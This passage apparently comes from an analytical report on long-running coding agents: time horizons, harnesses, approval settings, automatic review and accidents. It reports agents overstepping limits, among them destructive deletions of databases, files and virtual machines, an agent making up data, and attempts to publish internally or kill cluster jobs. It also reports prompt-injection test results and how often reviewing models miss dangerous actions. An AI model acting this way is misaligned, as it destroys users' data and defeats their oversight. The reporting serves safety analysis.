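Wojcik (2026) objected in *I mostly stopped using Ralph* that this version misses the purpose of the original. The add-on keeps the agent in the same session, so bad decisions from the third round are still in its context during the seventh. Sinha and colleagues' experiments make this a reasonable concern, at least for models that answer without reasoning first.

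Another critic objected to the wording of the add-on's instructions, which forbid the agent to give the finishing phrase untruthfully, even if it believes it is stuck or the task is impossible. *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* reported that Opus 4.5 repeatedly raised concerns about this wording. An agent that follows the rule on an impossible task has to continue until it reaches the limit on rounds, if the user set one.

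A restart loop can turn a low success rate into a high completion rate, but it also gives the agent more chances to pass a weak check with bad work. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of completing a job properly and a 2% chance of producing a faulty result that passes. The loop will almost certainly accept a result within 40 rounds, but that result has a one in six chance of being faulty. If the agent can't do the job at all but still has a 2% chance per round of passing the check, the loop has a 55% chance of accepting a faulty result within 40 rounds.

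### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and said it could work continuously for several hours, over thousands of steps. Its main example was from the Japanese company Rakuten, where the model had spent seven hours refactoring (restructuring existing code). Fortune (2025) attributed the Rakuten claim to a manager there, whose account Anthropic had supplied. Alex Albert of Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2025) that earlier models had worked coherently for perhaps 30 minutes to an hour.

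These figures are running times rather than time horizons. An agent can spend hours repeating a slow test, or take 20 minutes to finish a job that would take a person all day. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4 at 101 minutes. OpenAI's guide for engineering teams wrongly described METR's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for the leading models of August 2025 as "continuous work".

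Opus 4 was also better than earlier Claude models at keeping notes. When developers gave it access to local files, it saved information for later, such as a navigation guide it wrote while playing a Pokémon game. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic removed the planning tool that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used on one of its coding benchmarks, leaving only a command line and a file editor.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (19 November 2025) introduced the company's first model trained to keep working through compaction. OpenAI said it had seen the model work on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* noted that the company had shared no details of those tasks and that Anthropic had recently made similar claims about Sonnet 4.5.

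OpenAI's benchmark scores are more informative. The new model scored 79.9% on a set of freelance programming jobs, up from 66.3% for its predecessor, and 58.1% on a set of terminal tasks, up from 52.8%. But it ran at a higher reasoning setting, so some of the gain may have come from spending longer on each problem. A fairer comparison ran both models at the medium setting on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests. The new model did better while using 30% fewer reasoning tokens.

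Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days later. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that, at a medium setting, the model matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. Shorter output fills the context window more slowly, though files and test results still take up space. One customer reported 50% to 75% fewer errors in tool calls and in building or checking code. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and another praised the model's consistency over sessions of just 30 minutes.

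Lower prices also helped. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token as Opus 4, which made repeated attempts and separate evaluators more affordable.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and a coding version, GPT-5.2-Codex, a week later. The coding version used compaction to further improve performance on long tasks. By then, memory files, subagents and restart loops had been in use for months. The main improvement in the November and December releases was that the models worked better with such methods and in some cases needed fewer of them.

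### How much came from the harness

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by running the same model in different harnesses. METR did something close to this when it moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. The table shows METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon on the older set of tasks.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
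|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Under Inspect, the plausible range for Opus 4.5 was 106 to 1,258 minutes. In a task-by-task comparison, two models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria. METR suspected that those models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its instructions. On the newer task set, o3's results were almost identical, at 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

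Changing the model had a much larger effect. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about fivefold under either system. Among the models in the table, switching systems made the most difference to GPT-4o, whose horizon fell by about a third.

Both systems used METR's own general-purpose harnesses, so the result didn't show whether commercial products did better. Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested that in February 2026 by comparing Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. He also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, where several copies of the model propose actions and others choose the best.

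Neither Claude Code nor Codex had a clear advantage over the harness it was compared with. Jurkovic repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, but Triframe's lead was not statistically significant. Earlier tests with other models had also found no major advantage for the products.

Jurkovic checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. The products were still at a disadvantage in other ways. METR's versions of them were somewhat unpolished, and GPT-5 was not the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex, though he doubted that the tuned version would more than double the time horizon. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5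 did better with Triframe, so each product was compared with the better of METR's two harnesses for its model.

All four harnesses let the model run commands, read the results and try again. The comparison therefore suggests that a more elaborate harness added little on METR's tasks once the model had those basics, not that harnesses are unimportant. The uncertainty is wide enough that there could still be a moderate difference.

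The game-maker experiment is evidence to the contrary, since the same model produced a broken game alone and a playable one with a planner and an evaluator. Extra spending may explain part of that result, but METR's larger token budget barely helped Opus 4.5, which suggests that how the tokens are used also matters. An evaluator uses them to look for faults that the generator has missed. This may help most on large, loosely specified jobs, where the agent's own tests are least likely to cover everything the user wants.

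How much each part of the harness helps also depends on the model, so no fixed share of the improvement can be credited to the harness. Fresh starts were essential for Sonnet 4.5 on long jobs, but Anthropic found them to be "dead weight" with Opus 4.5, which no longer rushed to finish. With Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into one-feature rounds, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours. The evaluator remained useful for the hardest parts of a job but added unnecessary expense on the rest.

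Everyday use differs from METR's tests in ways that could favour Claude Code and Codex. METR's agents work alone, while the makers of these products designed them largely for people who answer questions and redirect the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its test runs by offering further help, although there was no user. In a passage reproduced on the writer Paul Ford's website, Ftrain, Anthropic cautioned against comparing METR's time horizons directly with how long Claude Code works between human messages. Even at the 99.9th percentile, that was about 42 minutes.

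Programmers at the end of 2025 also had trouble separating the effects of better models from those of better harnesses. Anthropic released Claude Code's new plan mode on the same day as Opus 4.5. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work better in Codex and made it the default model there on the day of its release.

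## Running without approval prompts: settings, safeguards and accidents

A programmer who wants an agent to work for hours has to decide what it may do without her permission. She has two separate controls, an approval setting that determines who decides whether an action goes ahead and a sandbox that limits what the action can reach. Codex's `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` flag, which can be shortened to `--yolo` (Willison, 2025), turns off both. Claude Code's equivalent turns off only the prompts.

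### Five ways to run an agent

| Setting | What it stops | Interruptions | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Any action the user rejects | One per file change or command | Whatever she approves by mistake |
| List of allowed commands | Unlisted commands, unless she approves them | Fewer as the list grows | Everything a listed command can do |
| Sandbox | Actions outside the permitted files and network addresses | Few, unless the job needs outside access | Everything inside, including any passwords |
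| No prompts | Nothing | None | Everything the user's own account can reach |
| Automatic review | Actions a second model judges dangerous or unauthorised | Few | Dangerous actions the second model misses |

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally required approval by default for every file write and shell command. The "/diff" repair would have needed at least four approvals, for two edits and two test runs. A turn with 300 such actions would need 300 approvals, which would take the programmer 50 minutes at ten seconds each. The agent also stops whenever she leaves the keyboard. The prompts protect her only from harm that she recognises. For example, a request to run `cleanup.py` looks routine unless she reads the script.

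A list of allowed commands removes the most pointless prompts. Claude Code has a built-in list of tools that can only read or search, and users can add their own rules. A narrow rule, such as one allowing a code formatter, carries little risk. A rule allowing Python is much riskier because a Python program can delete files, send data over the network or start other programs.

Many users wrote rules of the second kind. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created a rule for shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considered almost the same thing. The wording leaves unclear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Rules this broad brought users close to YOLO mode,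 even if they never switched it on.

A sandbox limits what the agent can do, so nobody has to judge individual commands. If the agent can write only to the project folder, a mistaken command to delete the user's photographs fails. Willison considered a container a reasonable precaution for most people but preferred to use somebody else's computer, such as an environment rented from GitHub. The worst outcomes there were an attacker stealing the project's code or bad code reaching the shared copy. Agents on a vendor's servers, such as OpenAI's hosted Codex, can skip the prompts by default for the same reason.

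Sandboxes differ in what they block. In *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval*, forum user thomas34298 quoted documentation saying that Codex needed approval to work outside the project folder or to run commands with network access. The user complained that its sandbox did not restrict reading, so the agent could open private keys elsewhere on the computer. Codex's developers suggested a container or virtual machine for people who wanted more isolation.

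Passwords and access keys create a second gap, because an agent confined to one folder can still destroy a company's live database if the folder contains the password and the sandbox permits the connection. Willison therefore advised giving agents credentials only for test systems and setting a low spending limit on any credential that can cost money. For one experiment with a hosting service, he created a separate account with a $5 budget and let Claude Code work freely inside it.

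The main drawback of a sandbox is maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* pointed out that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Some people respond by turning the sandbox off. The user who posted *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had given Codex full access because, inside the sandbox, it could create files only by running Python scripts. The user then lost about 240 GB from a roughly one-terabyte drive.

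An agent running without prompts or a sandbox can do whatever its user could do at the keyboard. Willison listed the dangers as destructive commands, theft of code or secrets, and attacks on other people's systems from the user's machine. He thought most people who ran YOLO mode accepted these risks.

Anthropic introduced its version of automatic review, auto mode, as a research preview in March 2026. The harness allows harmless actions, including edits to project files, and sends the rest to a second model, which checks whether each action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project), and the agent might start deleting branches on the server that colleagues share. The second model should block this, because the deletion is hard to reverse and the user may have meant only the copies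 on her own computer.

After a block, the agent is told the reason and looks for a safer method. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Blocks are fairly uncommon. Gusto, a payroll company, found at least one in about 10% of its sessions. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a version that combines three of the settings: listed commands run immediately, commands that can run in a sandbox do so, and a reviewing agent decides about everything else.

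### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's engineers reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August the company put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself mean users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of that difference comes from taste, since a programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design. But a plan also describes the work in terms she can judge, and she makes one decision instead of hundreds.

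To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had rejected. This implies that testers and auto mode both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automatic check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

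Testers also rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether the vendor placed these commands at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed in other ways. Still, the drop is consistent with what engineers call approval fatigue, in which people become less careful as prompts accumulate, and a job with hundreds of tool calls passes 50 prompts early.

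Anthropic was testing its own product and used the study to justify changing the default. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than a programmer connected to her employer's database. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. These conditions alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a professional would catch a dangerous command in a project she cares about.

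### What automatic review misses

The dangerous commands in the tester study were meant to be obvious. A harder test used 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped while working for Anthropic employees. Each had been refused by an employee or flagged afterwards. The version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March missed about nine of them (17%). Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

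In most of the misses the engineers examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. People reading the same conversation could disagree about such cases, which is one reason to give agents specific permissions.

Anthropic's check works in two stages. The first is fast, and the second more slowly reviews anything the first flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% of ordinary actions, or from 17 to roughly one on a job with 200 of them. It also let more dangerous actions through, which Anthropic accepted because users who face constant false alarms tend to turn a safeguard off.

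Anthropic also compared the two settings in real use. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. Actions that the user had not explicitly asked for and that were as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own settings and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each. Also, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall even if auto mode prevented no harmful actions.

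By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with approval prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but did not change defaults that existing users had chosen. It still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

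Claude Code did not yet have this middle option in November and December 2025, when some programmers found that agents had become dependable. They could answer the prompts, write exceptions, build a sandbox, or turn the prompts off and accept the risk.

### Accidents from overstepping

Anthropic's engineers sort dangerous actions by cause. An agent may overstep, which means that it understands the goal but takes liberties the user would have refused. It may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. Or an attacker may mislead it through prompt injection, with instructions planted in something it reads. (The engineers listed a model with goals of its own as a fourth possibility, but said in March 2026 that they did not see this in practice.)

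The best-known early case of overstepping came in July 2025, when an agent from Replit, a browser-based service for building software, deleted the live database of the business community SaaStr during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. It then made up data, according to State of AI's *When AI Code Hits Production*. SaaStr's instruction not to change anything evidently did not restrict what the agent was able to do, whereas separate access rights for the live database would have.

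The software company PocketOS lost its live database in April 2026 while its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* relayed his account that the agent went far beyond its task and that a cloud provider then deleted the backups too. Losing the backups did more harm than losing the database, since a company with a recent backup elsewhere could have restored its data.

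OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* on 26 June 2026, before it released GPT-5.6 widely. For one test, the company took the opening parts of real coding sessions from its own staff and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, continue each one with simulated tools. Sol was more likely to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI said the absolute rates remained low, and it advised people to supervise the agent, particularly on long jobs.

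In one of its examples, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others, shut down the programs running on them and removed working files. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence was partly to blame. Persistence also helps an agent finish long jobs, so training that makes an agent more useful when unattended can also make it more dangerous.

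Anthropic described similar behaviour by Claude. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another session, it tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs in progress. Auto mode blocked both attempts before they did any damage. Anthropic selected these success stories about its own product, but they also show that a leading developer's model was still attempting such actions in 2026.

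### Accidents from honest mistakes

An honest mistake can be as small as two characters. In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac with this command, which Willison (2025) reproduced:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

`rm -rf` deletes folders permanently and without confirmation. The first three folders have names typical of a software project, but `~/` stands for the user's entire home folder. Someone who read the whole command at an approval prompt could have stopped it. A sandbox that confined the agent to the project folder would have blocked it even if nobody had read the command.

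In late 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, likewise reported that an agent had deleted a whole drive.

The GPT-5.6 deletions of July 2026 are better documented because both the users and OpenAI described them. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac when the agent ran `rm -rf` in full-access mode. Bruno Lemos, a developer in Brazil, lost the contents of a live database after the agent ran tests that cleared its tables. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reported that a third user, Joey Kudish, recovered from backups.

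Sol sometimes deleted a user's home folder by mistake after trying to change `HOME`, the setting that stores the folder's location, to point to a temporary folder, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who led the Codex team (quoted by Willison, 2026, on 16 July). Sottiaux said this most commonly happened in full-access mode with the sandbox and automatic review both off. His explanation fits the loss of files on a personal computer, but it doesn't obviously cover Lemos's database. In that case the agent chose to run destructive tests, which looks more like a mixture of mistake and overstepping.

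The technology writer Daniel Vaughan (2026) said in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion had occurred in full-access mode without a sandbox, a stronger claim than OpenAI's "most commonly". One would expect this pattern even if the sandbox did not make the model more careful, because a sandbox blocks the same mistake with an error message, and people don't post those online.

OpenAI promised to change the model's standing instructions, steer users towards safer settings and add checks to the harness. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quoted Sottiaux as saying that such incidents happened "extremely rarely". In August the company updated Codex to verify a target before deleting it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarises The Decoder's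 reporting.

The actual accident rate behind "extremely rarely" is unknown. OpenAI investigated "a handful" of reports but did not say how many full-access sessions Sol had run, and some people who lose files never report it. The reported accidents can show what goes wrong and which settings allowed it, but not the risk per job that a programmer would need to decide whether skipping the prompts is worthwhile.

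### Prompt injection

None of the accidents above involved an attacker. In a December 2025 post, Willison (2025) observed that there had been no headline-grabbing example of prompt injection causing real economic harm, and wondered whether anyone would take it seriously without one. The evidence on prompt injection so far comes mainly from tests.

Those tests suggest that the models of late 2025 were still easy to mislead. OpenAI's system card lists scores for resisting known attacks hidden in search results and tool output, with 1 the best possible score. GPT-5.1 scored 0.42 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.57, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.91 in mid-2026. OpenAI designed the attacks to be difficult, so the scores don't measure how often an ordinary coding session would go wrong. But they show that an agent could become much better at finishing jobs while remaining poor at ignoring instructions planted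 by attackers.

The outside firm Trajectory Labs ran a broader comparison for Anthropic in July 2026. It tested agents ten times on each of 72 scenarios. Each scenario contained a planted attack that would have led to harm, such as stolen data or fraud, if it succeeded.

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
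| Recent Claude models in Claude Code, prompts bypassed | 0.09% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |

Automatic review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded against Sol. Almost no attacks would have succeeded against the Claude models even without it, so most of their resistance in this test came from the models themselves. Anthropic paid for the evaluation, and Trajectory Labs' browser connection lacked the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser products. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

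A low failure rate is less reassuring for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying and can plant the same text where thousands of agents will read it. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker whose text reaches 1,000 agents has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one. Limiting what each agent can access therefore matters even when nearly every attack fails.

### Does a clean record justify skipping the prompts?

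Many programmers who skip approval prompts have never had an accident. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that this experience can mislead them. He borrowed the idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had known for years that seals in the booster rockets could fail, but the shuttle kept returning safely and NASA came to treat the risk as normal.

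Rehberger saw the same drift in companies that let language models take consequential actions. He mainly argued that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Each shortcut starts as a temporary exception. When nothing goes wrong, it becomes the usual practice and people forget why the safeguard existed.

Willison recognised this in himself, writing at the end of 2025 that he ran agents in YOLO mode all the time despite knowing the risks. It hadn't caused him any harm yet, he wrote, "and that's the problem". In May 2026, he admitted that his reviews of finished code had become lax in much the same way.

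Arithmetic supports Rehberger. Suppose a programmer delegates ten jobs a day for 200 working days, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster. She has an 82% chance of finishing the year without one. If she does, she can infer from her 2,000 jobs that the risk is probably below 0.15% per job, a limit 15 times the true figure. A personal record of this length can rule out a reckless setup, but it is too short to show whether the risk of losing a company's data is acceptable.

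The main reply to critics is that they compare YOLO mode with an attentive reviewer, and such reviewers are rare. Anthropic's engineers wrote that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". They considered auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had been skipping all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully approved every action. By August, after the tester study, the company was arguing that typical users were not careful and that automatic review was safer for most of them.

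Rehberger's argument supports part of this reply. A user who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has also learned from a run without accidents, and the testers' falling rejection rate is what normalised deviance would look like over a single session. Approval prompts can make a company appear to have human oversight even when users have stopped reading them.

But the reply supports automatic review much more than it supports removing every check. Even the inattentive testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while YOLO mode without a sandbox stops none. Prompts also slow the agent down enough for a user to notice that a job has gone in a strange direction. Willison made a stronger case for YOLO mode in 2025, arguing that a sandbox or a rented machine can limit the damage without relying on anyone's attention.

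Another defence is that standards of caution change as tools improve. A programmer writing as rob137 (2026) noted in *yolo mode* that developers now ship software without the detailed inspection that people may once have considered essential. The writer argued that they stopped because the tools earned their trust, and expected the same to happen with agents.

The analogy fits some routine work, but people trust an established tool because it behaves the same way from year to year. Developers replace the model behind a coding agent every few months, and the newer model can overstep more often, as GPT-5.6 Sol did compared with GPT-5.5. A programmer who left full access on after a year without accidents on older models would have been relying on evidence about a different agent.

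## How long a task agents could finish

METR's time horizons compare old and new models more fairly than a programmer's own experience does, because METR gives the models the same timed tasks. If agents improved abruptly in November 2025, a model released that month should have a time horizon well above the earlier trend.

### From timed people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a program that scores the result.

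1. It pays skilled people to do each task against the clock, typically collecting about four attempts. They have about five years' experience on average and earn bonuses for speed or success. According to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, an attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
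2. It runs the agent six times on each task. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Some tasks are variants of one another, so each task in a large family gets less weight.
4. It finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

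log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and METR fits α and β separately for each agent. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and β determines how fast they fall as tasks get longer. METR first estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of finishing a 59-minute task and an 80% chance of finishing a 15-minute one, which means its odds halve whenever a task doubles in length. The odds are four to one at about 15 minutes, two to one at about 30, even at 59, and about one to two (a 33% chance) at two hours.

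A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

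A time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than a person would, because they look up less and often write in one go what a person writes in several drafts. A series of small jobs doesn't count as a long task. In METR's example, an agent that solves 1,000 one-hour maths problems has only done one-hour tasks, because 1,000 people could have shared the work. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

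### The 2025 figures on two sets of tasks

METR measured the main models of 2025 on its original suite of 170 tasks. In January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 to make a new suite of 228. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
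| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81–411) | No new estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The fivefold growth in task length from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 is strong evidence that agents improved during the year, because the two models' intervals are wide but don't overlap.

The path between them is much less certain. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% on the new suite, although the model had not changed, while Opus 4.5's rose by only 11%. METR attributed such differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance. At the rates of progress METR was measuring, new models would take about three months to raise the estimate by 55%.

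### Was there a jump in November?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 109 days later. If the horizon doubles every D days, it should grow by a factor of 2^(109/D) over that period. METR calculated D for each suite from models released since 2023, and again from those released since 2024. The next table uses each value of D to project Opus 4.5's horizon from GPT-5's, and compares the projection with METR's measurement.

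| Trend | Doubling time | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite, since 2023 | 165 days | 218 minutes | 289 minutes |
| Original suite, since 2024 | 109 days | 276 minutes | 289 minutes |
| January suite, since 2023 | 131 days | 381 minutes | 320 minutes |
| January suite, since 2024 | 89 days | 500 minutes | 320 minutes |

On the original suite, Opus 4.5 did a third better than the trend since 2023 would suggest, but on the January suite it did about a sixth worse. Whether it beat the trend therefore depends on the choice of tasks. All four expected values also fall well inside the intervals for Opus 4.5.

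This test slightly favors the idea of steady progress because METR's trend lines include Opus 4.5 itself. A forecast made beforehand avoids this problem. On 20 August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put that year's doubling time at about 135 days and noted that progress had come without very large jumps. His rate gives about 242 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original suite, and the measured value was 289, or 20% higher. That gap is small compared with the interval around the measured value, which runs from under two hours to 21 hours.

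GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another leading coding model, came out five days before Opus 4.5. METR measured it at 173 minutes, below the roughly 214 minutes that the 165-day trend had reached by then. Since Opus 4.5 was above the trend, the two results look more like ordinary variation between models than a general jump.

This evidence is too coarse to rule out a jump, even a doubling within a few weeks. The January interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is consistent with anything from no improvement since GPT-5 to a more than threefold improvement. An interval for the ratio between the two models would probably be narrower, because both attempted the same tasks.

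There is better evidence that growth sped up over a longer period. In METR's first trend, covering 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling every 230 days). The acceleration may partly reflect METR's choice of tasks, but if it is real, it began well over a year before November 2025. It could still have felt sudden, because at the faster rate, a programmer who tried an agent in June and came back in December would have found that the horizon had roughly tripled.

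### Little change on half-hour tasks

The 80% horizon grew little. tdko recorded 20 minutes for o3 and Claude Opus 4, the best before August 2025, and 25 minutes for GPT-5. METR then estimated 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27 for Opus 4.5 on the original suite. If the horizon had doubled every 165 days, it would have grown from GPT-5's 25 minutes to about 40 by the time Opus 4.5 came out.

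For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was almost 11 times the 80% horizon. The constant-hazard formula assumes that an agent has the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. Under that formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes should have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The next table uses METR's two figures for each model to calculate the chance of success at other task lengths, and its last column shows what a constant hazard would give for Opus 4.5.

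| Task length | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 78% | 79% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% | 87% |
| 2 hours | 53% | 63% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 53% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 27% | 43% | 32% |

Nearly all the improvement between August and November was on long tasks. On half-hour tasks, both models failed more than one time in five.

This matters because a programmer may need an agent to be dependable on short jobs or merely worth trying on long ones. In the earlier four-hour example, the agent needed a 46% success rate to save time if review missed one failure in 20 and each missed failure took 40 hours to deal with. On these curves, GPT-5 falls short of that rate and Opus 4.5 passes it, so a programmer with such jobs would have had a good reason to start delegating them in late November, after a moderate improvement in the agent. But if her review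 missed one failure in five, the agent would need 71%, and neither model came close. Without review, it would need 91%, which Opus 4.5 didn't reach even on half-hour tasks.

The curve for Opus 4.5 has an odd shape partly because of the kinds of task METR used. The model succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity problems, but on about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. A single smooth curve through such results has to be shallow, which puts the 50% and 80% points far apart. In everyday use, a programmer would do better to learn which kinds of task the agent can handle than to rely on their length.

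METR's fitting method also affects the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites figures that METR reported that month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original suite, about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 at 80%. The first estimates had been 59 and 15, so the gap had narrowed. METR also tried other curves, and the largest changes it found would put the horizons of Opus 4.5 at 188 minutes at 50% and 54 at 80%, close to what a constant hazard predicts.

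Nguyen and Fithian give another reason not to rely on small differences in the 80% figures. They refitted METR's data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks hardly became more difficult for the models between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because an agent's success rate changes little between two and 30 minutes, a slight improvement could move the point where it crosses 80% by many minutes, so horizons of 25, 27 and 32 minutes may not reflect a real ranking.

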